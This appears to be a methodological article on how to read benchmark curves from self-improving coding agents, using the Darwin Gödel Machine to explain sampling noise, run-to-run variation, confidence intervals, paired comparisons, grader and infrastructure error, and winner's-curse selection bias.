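# Statistical evidence from few, short and noisy self-improvement runs

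## How a self-improvement curve is produced

A self-improving agent is an AI system that rewrites part of itself, tests the new version, and then uses that version to make further changes. Many of the best-known examples write software. The core of such an agent is a language model, a neural network trained on text, which produces commands and program code. The model runs inside a layer of ordinary software called the scaffold, which consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it uses to run commands and edit files, and the logic that determines when an answer is final. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improving systems by what they change. Some update the model's internal parameters, while others rewrite only the scaffold, which is typically faster and easier to undo.

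Groups that build scaffold-rewriting agents usually publish a curve of benchmark score against rounds of rewriting. Forecasters care about these curves because they look like a direct measurement of AI improving AI. They want to know how fast the score rises and whether it levels off. Both answers depend on how the group produced the points, and the plot shows little of that process.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a good worked example. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail, including the names of the test tasks, and the paper's repository provides the code and a link to the model output logs from the experiments. DGM is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real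 AI systems, so DGM instead changes the code, runs the new agent on a benchmark and checks the score. That score is an estimate with some error, so unlike a valid proof, it does not settle whether the change helps.

### One round, step by step

A search is one complete run, from the first agent to the last round. It begins with a single, deliberately simple agent that has one prompt, a tool for running shell commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Every later version, or candidate, descends from this agent. The archive is the stored set of candidates.

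Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If α is the score and n the number of children that can still edit code, the agent gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the program draws parents in proportion to w. A childless agent at 50% has a weight of 0.50, and a childless agent at 20% has about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight is also down to 0.05, so the search drifts back towards neglected branches. Every agent keeps some chance, except one with a perfect score, which the rule leaves out. The α in the formula is the measured score, luck included. An agent that would solve 40% of tasks in the long run but happens to score 50% gets nearly twice the weight it should (0.50 against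 0.27), so a lucky score steers the search as well as lifting the plot.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses a task that the parent failed. It reads the parent's code, the log of the attempt, the resulting patch (the set of code changes), and the hidden tests with their results. The prompt calls for one general improvement to the agent, not a fix specific to that task, written like a GitHub bug report. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of agents memorizing the hidden tests. Still, the tasks used to compute the score have already influenced the edit by this point.

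The parent then handles the bug report like any other programming task, except that it edits its own code. In the SWE-bench search, one edit let the file viewer show a chosen range of lines. Another made the agent check its patch and start over if the patch was empty or changed only test files, with a limit of three attempts in total. A human engineer might make changes like these in an afternoon, and both ended up in the final best agent.

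The program now scores the child on benchmark tasks. If the child compiles and can still edit code, it enters the archive, however low its score. Otherwise the program discards it. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children entered the archive, or about 41 out of 80.

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 rounds. In their main text, each round produces one agent, so a search yields 80 new agents in total. Two rounds run in parallel on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. In the appendix pseudocode, however, each pass through the loop selects a set of parents, so anyone recounting from the logs would need to check which meaning of "round" applies.

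Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) writes all the edits and attempts the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempts the Polyglot tasks. These models, the rule for choosing parents and the way the archive works stay fixed during a search because DGM cannot modify them. A rising curve therefore means that the scaffold gets more out of the same model.

Large gains from scaffold edits are plausible even without DGM's data. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a related benchmark with one early scaffold and 28.3% with a much better one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks scores, records a significant rise in model performance after a February 2026 upgrade that changed the scaffold, test environments and token limits together. Whether better coding scores also mean a better self-improver is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues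 assume that they do, since editing one's own code is a coding task, and they call this a key assumption.

### What the two benchmarks ask of an agent

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report or request and the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the bug or add the feature. It never sees the tests used to grade its edit. Some of these tests fail before the correct change and pass after it. The others pass both before and after, and catch edits that break something else. The agent gets full credit if all the tests pass and none otherwise.

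The word "Verified" refers to OpenAI's screening of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench by 93 software developers. Three people labeled each task, and OpenAI removed any task in which even one of them found a serious flaw, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The remaining tasks are mostly small. Annotators judged that 196 of the 500 would take a developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. In a sample examined in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reference solutions change about 17 lines on average. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe the benchmark as focused on simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. Some faulty tasks got through the screening, which limits how high a score can meaningfully go.

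Polyglot comes from Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding agent Aider. Its tasks are programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and the agent usually writes a solution from scratch in a single file. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because it is less well known, so its tasks are less likely to be in the models' training data.

Scores on both benchmarks are pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves with the one answer it submits. Aider's public ranking uses pass@2, which allows a second try after the agent has seen the test results once. If an agent solves 20 of 50 exercises on the first try and 5 more on the second, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@2 is 50%, so the two scores are not comparable. Under pass@1, an agent can still draft several answers and submit the one it rates best. Some of DGM's later agents do this, and the better agents generally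 cost more to run than the first one.

### Ten tasks, then sixty, then two hundred

Testing every child on a full benchmark would cost too much, so DGM scores in stages. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. Children that pass attempt another 50. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more, for 200 in total. The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb based on the noise in preliminary runs. On Polyglot, each child attempts 10 tasks, and those that solve more than 40% go on to a 50-task set.

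Points on one curve therefore rest on different numbers of tasks, and some are much less certain than others. The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a share p of n tasks solved, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. An agent that solves 30 of 60 tasks scores 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, here from 37% to 63%. If someone repeated the measurement many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the agent's true success rate. The same 50% score has a standard error of about 3.5 points when measured on 200 tasks and about 16 points when measured on 10.

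This arithmetic treats the tasks as independent random draws from a larger pool, an assumption that DGM's tasks don't quite meet. The 50 tasks of the middle stage follow a published selection meant to represent the whole benchmark, but by a count of the task list in the paper's appendix, 25 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation tool. All of the first 10 come from Django. The last 140 add 118 more Django tasks and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy, so the full 200 cover three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them come from Django. When a candidate moves up from 60 tasks to 200, its score becomes more precise, but Sphinx's share of the tasks falls from 42% to about 13%, and the change in mixture alone may shift the score. Polyglot has a milder version of the problem. For example, the exercise "wordy" appears in four languages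 among the 50 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench subset and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks. Because 50 tasks are so few, Zhang and colleagues also ran the first and best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The paper's abstract reports these full-benchmark scores, as does *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, with which three of the five authors are affiliated. The first agent scored almost the same on both sets of tasks, but the best agent, which was chosen for its score on the small set, scored more than seven points lower on the full benchmark.

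Other systems have long since passed these 2025 results. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* puts the best scores at 80.9%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Scores for self-improving systems have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later ones, built on other models, at 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset. DGM's scores don't show what agents can do now, but its experimental design is still worth studying because anyone drawing a curve of this kind has to make the same choices about tasks, stages and which agent to report.

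### Three lines in one plot

DGM's progress plot for SWE-bench contains three lines from the same search, and they answer different questions.

- **The average of all working candidates.** Lucky and unlucky scores largely cancel in an average, so if the edits did nothing this line should stay close to the first agent's true success rate. That makes it the best of the three for judging whether a typical surviving candidate is better than the starting point. It leaves out the broken children, though, which were nearly half of the total. It is also slow to respond, since early weak agents remain in the archive.
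- **The best score so far.** This line tracks the highest score that any candidate in the archive has reached by each round. It can rise or stay level and can never fall, so one lucky score lifts it for good. The headline 50.0% is its last point. It shows what the search has found by its own measurements, and some upward movement would appear even if no candidate were any better than the first.
- **The lineage of the final agent.** Here the authors start from the eventual winner and trace its ancestors back to the first agent. The line shows which edits led to the result and in what order.

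Scores along the lineage fell at rounds 4 and 56, where a child scored below its parent but its descendants later outscored every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues take the two dips as support for keeping weak agents in the archive, and Sakana AI likewise credits some low-scoring ancestors with features behind later breakthroughs. They may be right, but the dips alone are not enough to establish this, because a child as good as its parent would often score a few points lower on 60 tasks by chance. Zhang and colleagues could also trace this lineage only after they knew which agent had won, so it necessarily ends at a high score.

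### Questions to put to a curve

The details above lead to questions about any published self-improvement curve, starting with a single point and ending with how a forecaster can use the whole curve.

1. How far might one score move if the same agent tried the same tasks again, or tried different ones?
2. How much of the rise comes from reporting the highest of many uncertain scores?
3. Did the tasks behind the reported score also guide the search, and how much does that inflate the result?
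4. How many complete searches did the authors run, and are there enough to support a claim that one method beats another?
5. Can the benchmark still register improvement at the level the curve has reached, or are the remaining tasks too few or too faulty?
6. Where the line goes flat, has the search really stopped producing better agents?
7. Which extra runs and which published numbers would let a forecaster use the result?

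## How uncertain a single benchmark score is

If someone tested the same agent twice, the two scores would probably differ. Part of the difference would come from chance in the agent's attempts, since a language model picks each piece of text partly at random. If the second test used different tasks, chance in the choice of tasks would add to the difference. These two errors are worth separating because they shrink in different ways and some questions involve only one of them.

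### Luck with attempts and luck with tasks

Let p_i be the chance that an agent solves task i in one attempt. Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random from a large pool, lets the agent try each task k times, and averages all the results. The variance of that average (the square of its standard error) can be derived in three steps.

1. On one fixed task, a single attempt has variance p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging k independent attempts divides this by k.
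2. The task is itself a random draw, and some tasks are easier than others. This adds Var(p_i), the variance of the success chances across the pool.
3. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides the total by n.

So

Var(score) = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nk)

where E means the average over the pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for language model benchmarks in general. The term Var(p_i)/n is the task-sampling error. The other term is the run-to-run variation, which remains even if the tasks never change.

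Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks in the pool and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. On 60 random tasks with one attempt each, both will score about 50%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. If the tester reruns them on the same 60 tasks, the first agent gets exactly the same score again, while the second typically lands several points away. Real agents fall somewhere in between. With one attempt per task, the variance from the choice of tasks and the variance between reruns always add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average success rate and n is the number of tasks. This formula gives the total variance but not how much of it would show up in a rerun.

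These are the totals at a score of 50% with one attempt per task, by arithmetic from the formula:

| Tasks | Where DGM has this number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First stage | 15.8 points |
| 60 | After the second stage | 6.5 points |
| 200 | After the third stage | 3.5 points |
| 500 | All of SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 points |

An estimate of how good an agent is in general has to account for both terms. The task-sampling error doesn't matter if the question is only whether an edit helped on these 60 tasks, because the tasks are fixed. Forecasters mostly care about the general question, but a self-improvement curve usually comes closer to answering the narrow one.

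The distinction also affects whether to use more tasks or more attempts per task. In Miller's worked example, the tasks' success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes Var(p_i) equal to 1/12 and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) equal to 1/6. Going from one attempt per task to two cuts the variance of the score by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the error from sampling tasks remains. With 240 attempts and the same assumptions, trying 240 tasks once each measures general ability with a standard error of 3.2 points, while trying 60 tasks four times each gives 4.6. If the question is only about those 60 tasks, trying each four times instead of once lowers the standard error from 5.3 points to 2.6.

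### What happens when the same agent runs ten times

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation directly. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. That makes 60,000 attempts. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, a word or piece of a word. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely one.)

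Within a combination, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the better guide to how far off a single score may be, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues, a separate group who found a median of 1.2 points in their own SWE-bench Verified experiments, so variation of this size doesn't seem limited to one laboratory.

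All ten runs used the same tasks, so their spread reflects only run-to-run variation, which can then be separated from task-sampling error. Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open-weight model, averaged 23.9% on the R2E-Gym scaffold at its recommended temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. For one run on 500 random tasks, the simple formula gives a total standard error of √(0.239 × 0.761 / 500), or 1.9 points. Variances add, so the task-sampling part is √(1.9² − 1.4²), or about 1.3 points. Run-to-run variation therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the variance.

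Both parts grow in proportion to 1/√n as the number of tasks, n, falls. The table below rescales the same figures, on the assumption that the smaller sets are random draws and that attempts at different tasks are independent.

| Tasks | Run-to-run variation | Task-sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 13.5 |

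So if an agent like this one were tested again on the same 60 tasks, with no change to its code, its score would typically differ from its average by about four points.

The split is rough because ten runs give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. By the usual normal-theory calculation, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 point to 1.9, the ceiling set by the simple formula. At temperature 0, the same agent averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, close to the ceiling of just under 1.9 for that score. If 1.8 were the true value, nearly every task would have to be about equally hard, which is implausible. Either the ten runs happened to spread unusually widely, or something such as a busy server pushed many attempts within one run in the same direction. The experiment also did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model DGM used for SWE-bench, so the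 table gives only an order of magnitude for DGM.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation, and in Bjarnason and colleagues' data it didn't even reduce it. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they split up the work and which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can tip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. From then on, the model is continuing a different text. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, was run on a minimal scaffold called nano-agent. Its attempts typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in an attempt thousands of tokens long.

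A small difference between two runs can decide the result. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 tried to make Django's Paginator class work in a standard Python loop. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one wrote that it would search for the class, and the other that it would check the source code. The first run looked only in the file where it expected the class to be, and later put the new code in a place that broke the syntax. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

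Many tasks give mixed results like this. With DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, the average success rate was 34.4%. In a random set of five attempts, the agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed results. A stronger model, Devstral-2 on nano-agent, solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, which still leaves over a quarter with mixed results.

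Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore a poor way to get a cleaner curve. Miller advises against it on theoretical grounds too. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the low temperature turns each into 0 or 1, the run-to-run variation disappears, but Var(p_i) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which raises the minimum error in estimating general ability. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the behavior being tested. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

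Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, each agent needs about nine full runs on the 500 tasks for a 2-point improvement to be statistically significant four times out of five. A 1-point improvement needs 36 runs per agent. These figures are for improvement on the benchmark's own tasks. Most self-improvement searches rely on a single run on far fewer tasks.

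### Intervals for very small sets

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. With only ten tasks, the interval can fail. If an agent solves 0 of 10 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed. If an agent solves 2 of 10, the interval starts below 0%.

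The interval is also too narrow on average. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 test results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly. If all ten observed results are failures, for example, every resample is also ten failures, so the interval has zero width.

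Two replacements worked well, and both are a line or two of code. The Wilson interval includes every true rate p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that would hold if p were the true rate:

|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because the standard error comes from p and not from the observed score, it doesn't vanish when the score is 0% or 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Here is how the methods compare, by calculation:

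| Solved | Normal interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 6% to 52% |
| 30 of 60 | 37% to 63% | 38% to 62% | 38% to 62% |
| 57 of 60 | 89% to 101% | 86% to 98% | 86% to 98% |

The choice of interval method makes little difference for a mid-range score on 60 tasks, but it matters for DGM's ten-task stage and will matter more as scores approach 100%. With any method, the interval for a small task set is wide. A later self-improving system solved 47 of 60 tasks (78.3%), and the Wilson interval for that score runs from 66% to 87%.

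On Polyglot, the ten-task stage also determines which children go on to the 50-task set, because a child must solve at least five of the ten tasks to advance. If the ten tasks were a random draw, the binomial distribution implies that an agent with a true success rate of 50% would miss that mark 38% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 30% would reach it 15% of the time. The cutoff therefore lets some mediocre children through and leaves some good ones with only a ten-task score.

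### Comparing a child with its parent

A self-improvement curve is mostly a series of comparisons, and a comparison of two agents on the same tasks is more precise than the two separate intervals suggest. If a task is hard for the parent, it's probably hard for the child too. Subtracting the results task by task cancels this shared difficulty. In general, the variance of the difference is

(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B))/n

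where s_A and s_B are the two agents' results on a task and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the agents tend to find the same tasks easy. An unpaired comparison leaves the last term out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the parent solves 24 of 60 tasks and the child solves 30, a lead of 10 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives that difference a standard error of 9.0 points. Suppose also that both solved 20 of the tasks, only the child solved 10, and only the parent solved 4. The paired standard error is then about 6.1 points, which is usefully smaller, but the 95% interval still runs from roughly −2 to 22 points. A sign test, which needs no normal approximation, uses only the 14 tasks that exactly one agent solved. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that solved such a task, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur 18% of the time.

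The saving from pairing can be larger than Miller's paper implies. In its worked example, two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and correlate at 0.5, and the paper gives the reduction in variance from pairing as a third. Its own formula gives a half, because the variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12 with pairing and 1/6 without. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time then takes about 730 questions, rather than the 969 printed in the paper.

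Pairing can't remove run-to-run variation, because chance affects each agent's result on a task independently. If a child is exactly as good as its parent on every task, the Qwen3-32B figures above imply that the paired difference on 60 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 7.8 points if the agents had attempted different tasks. Such a child would score at least three tasks lower than its parent nearly one time in four, so the dips in DGM's winning lineage may be due to chance. On the same assumptions, one run of each agent on those 60 tasks would detect a real improvement four times out of five only if it were at least about 16 points.

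DGM's headline rise from 20% to 50% is well beyond noise of this size. Even without pairing, the difference between those two scores on 60 tasks has a standard error of 8.3 points. The individual steps are uncertain because they are usually gains of only a few points. The exact final score is also uncertain, and choosing the best of many candidates biases it upwards.

Pairing requires results for each task, not just totals, and DGM's public logs include them. If a parent was scored on 200 tasks and a child on 60, they should be compared only on the 60 they share, because the other 140 have a different mix of projects. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard paired intervals were also too narrow on small sets, and recommend a Bayesian version that models the correlation between the agents. Separate Bayesian estimates for each agent are a reasonable, simpler fallback, but they give a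 wider interval.

### When a subset represents the benchmark

All the task-sampling figures so far assume random draws. A random subset is unbiased, and its likely error is known. The error is a bit smaller when estimating the score on the full benchmark rather than coding ability in general. A random 200 of the 500 tasks leaves only 300 unseen, which multiplies the task-sampling variance by 300/500, or 0.6.

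Other subsets are hand-picked or optimized to behave like the full benchmark. SWE-bench-verified-mini, the 50 tasks in DGM's middle stage, is supposed to do this at a tenth of the size. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark on dynamic charts, makes this goal precise. It chooses 300 items to minimize a weighted sum of four mismatches with the full set: each pilot model's accuracy, the gaps between pairs of models, item difficulty, and content mix. A subset that closely matches the full set on all four will reproduce the full benchmark's results for the pilot models, and probably for similar ones.

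But self-improvement is an attempt to produce agents unlike the pilot models, and a subset chosen using those models may not work for the new agents. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested several methods that chose a tenth of the questions using results from weaker models (the bottom 50% or 70%) and then estimated the scores of the top 30%. All but one did worse than averaging over a random sample of questions, because they relied on patterns among the weaker models that no longer held for the stronger ones. The test used seven language model datasets and no self-improving coding agents, but it has the same structure as a search in which the late candidates are much better than anything available when someone chose the tasks.

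The lower score of DGM's best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because choosing that agent by its score on the 50-task set would be enough to produce a gap in the same direction.

Similar tasks cause a further problem. The formula counts each task as a separate piece of information, and two bug reports from the same project may not be. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up how far results within each group of related tasks move together:

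SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum is about zero if results within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation if they always agree. For Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, a set of 250 math problems in ten languages each, and three times the simple one on DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage. Like MGSM, Polyglot repeats exercises in several languages, though on a smaller scale.

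DGM's 60 SWE-bench tasks come from just two projects, Django and Sphinx. Two groups are too few to estimate a clustered standard error reliably, and Bowyer and colleagues show that even the clustered formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples. An agent could also have learned habits that suit Django, and more testing on these tasks would not show how well it works on other projects. Measuring general coding ability therefore requires enough projects as well as enough tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) discusses how to plan evaluations that account for both.

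### Graders and machines

A test can give the wrong result for an agent's patch because the outcome can also depend on installed packages, network access, time limits and memory. This source of error is not included in the analysis so far.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked this for DGM itself in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. The project's archive records 6,006 evaluations of 245 agent versions, each evaluation being one version's result on one task. They selected 1,929 of these, covering the highest-scoring versions and every version of the full system that had gone through the full task set, and reran the tests on the saved patches three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Before the reruns, they fixed the protocol and the code and predicted that nothing important would change.

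Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave inconsistent verdicts across reruns, both on the same Sphinx task. Another 23, or 1.2%, disagreed consistently with the archived record. The causes were mundane:

- Seven followed a revision of the list of tests that a patch has to pass.
- Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated rerun could not reach.
- Seven were on one Django task, and the authors never found out why. On a second machine these seven disagreements didn't recur.

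Rebuilding the software environments from newer versions changed the majority verdict in 16 evaluations. None of this altered which agent was best or how DGM ranked against its two reduced versions. The best agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the unstable verdicts narrowed that lead by at most one task.

This is good evidence that DGM's grader is close to deterministic and that its recorded scores are not an artifact of flaky tests. But Ding and colleagues only graded frozen patches. They didn't rerun the search or have any agent attempt a task again, so their results include none of the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. If DGM's agents vary as much as Qwen3-32B did, the difference between two agents on 200 tasks has a run-to-run standard error of about 3.1 points, or six tasks, compared with the one task that came from the grader. The study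 also tested only a large lead that was known beforehand, not the many closer decisions a search makes along the way.

The machine can affect the score more while the agent is still working. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or processor allocation, and the loosest had no limits. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the score rose by 6 points and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

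Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. As the allocation increased to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources let the agent install large packages and run memory-intensive tests, so it solved tasks it couldn't solve before. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, raising the allocation to five times the baseline added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic gives no significance test for this smaller effect, but advises skepticism about differences below 3 points unless the setups being compared are documented and matched.

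Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, cite more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21 in which the pass rate varied noticeably with container allocation and random seed, even though the model and scaffold were fixed. They report these figures second-hand in a paper that argues for a position, and they work for a company that sells tools for coding agents. Infrastructure problems can also affect which tasks are counted. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of such problems. If an agent solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

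Adding more tasks doesn't shrink errors of this kind, because a memory limit applies to every task. Within one search, the errors largely cancel if every candidate runs on the same machines with the same limits. They can still distort the curve when candidates use different amounts of resources, as DGM's do once some of them draft several solutions per task. A tight limit could hide part of a real gain from such an edit, and a generous one could produce a gain that disappears on ordinary hardware. If the load on the machines changes during a long search, early and late candidates run the same tasks under different conditions.

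## Why picking the best score exaggerates progress

Suppose none of DGM's edits had helped or hurt. Every working candidate would then solve 20% of tasks in the long run, just like the first agent. Their measured scores would still differ by chance, and the best-so-far curve would rise because it keeps only the highest score. The resulting overestimate is called selection bias, or the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

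### The curve that luck alone would draw

If N equally good candidates each get an independent score with standard deviation σ around the true rate p, the highest score is on average

p + κ_N × σ

where κ_N is the expected highest value among N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.17 for 41. Textbooks often approximate it as √(2 ln N), but as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, that works only for large N. At four draws it gives 1.67.

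DGM produced about 41 working candidates in 80 rounds. If all of them attempted the same 60 tasks, the scores of identical agents would differ only by run-to-run variation, which is about 4.0 points based on the Qwen3-32B figures. The upper limit for this variation is 5.2 points, the full binomial error for an agent that scores 20%. The table shows the expected best score calculated from each value.

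| Working candidates | Rounds (approx.) | Run-to-run variation only | Full binomial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 20 | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| 20 | 39 | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| 41 | 80 | 28.7% | 31.2% |

So a search that achieved nothing would be expected to report an improvement of 9 to 11 points. (Using the exact binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation raises the last figure to 31.8%.)

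The shape of this null curve is as misleading as its height. More than half of the rise comes in the first ten rounds, and the last 40 rounds add between 1 and 2 points. Doubling the search to 160 rounds would add about one more point. Averaged over many searches, the curve resembles the results of a method that makes quick early gains and then has diminishing returns. A single search would show about three upward steps after the first candidate, with long flat stretches between them.

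Repeating the search wouldn't reveal the exaggeration. The highest of 41 scores varies only about half as much as a single score, so if several searches made no real improvement, their best scores would typically fall within 2 or 3 points of their average, even though all of them would be too high.

In the formula, the bias is proportional to σ, so using four times as many tasks would halve it, while doubling the number of candidates would hardly change it. With very small task sets, the bias becomes large. If each of the 41 candidates attempted only ten tasks, the best score would average 50%, even though every agent's true rate is 20%. DGM's later scoring stages protect against this extreme case.

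### How much of DGM's 50% could be luck

DGM's final score is far above the null curve, and it rests on 200 tasks, where a 20% agent's score has a standard error of only 2.8 points. The null also can't easily explain how any candidate reached the 200-task stage, which required solving at least 25 of the 60 screening tasks. If 41 agents each had a true rate of 20%, the exact binomial chance that even one would advance is about 0.4%, yet eight candidates have scores on the full set.

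This last argument assumes that the search followed its published rules, which is hard to confirm. The released code requires four successes on the first ten tasks before a child can continue, but Ding and colleagues found that 38 of the 89 retained candidates across DGM's three system variants had fewer than four, so they could not reconstruct the intermediate selections. The comparison of 50% with 20% doesn't depend on this assumption.

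Luck alone doesn't explain the gain, but the size of the gain is still uncertain because luck could have raised the 50.0% score in two ways. First, the 200 tasks include the 60 used to decide which agents advanced. Those 60 tasks make up 30% of the final average, so an agent whose screening score was 5 points too high by luck would gain 1.5 points in that average. Second, the reported agent is the best of the eight. If all eight were equally good, the highest of their 200-task scores would be 3 to 5 points too high on average, depending on whether σ is the run-to-run variation (2.2 points) or the full binomial error (3.5 points).

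The finalists probably weren't equally good. The best agent led the runner-up by 6.5 points, whereas the top two of eight equally good agents would typically be 1 or 2 points apart. If the finalists really differed in ability, luck explains less of the difference in their scores.

We can estimate a rough upper limit on the overstatement without knowing how the search chose its finalists. On average, luck can't have added more to the winner's score than it would have added to the luckiest of all 41 candidates on the 200 tasks, which is between 5 and 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from the reported score still leaves a gain of more than 20 points over the first agent. An overstatement of one or a few points seems more likely.

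The score on the 140 tasks outside the screening set would help narrow this down, but the published total of 100 solved tasks doesn't determine it. The best agent solved 64 of the 140 (46%) if it solved 36 of the 60 screening tasks, or 75 (54%) if it solved only 25, the minimum for advancing. Anyone can compute the split by processing the logs that Zhang and colleagues published.

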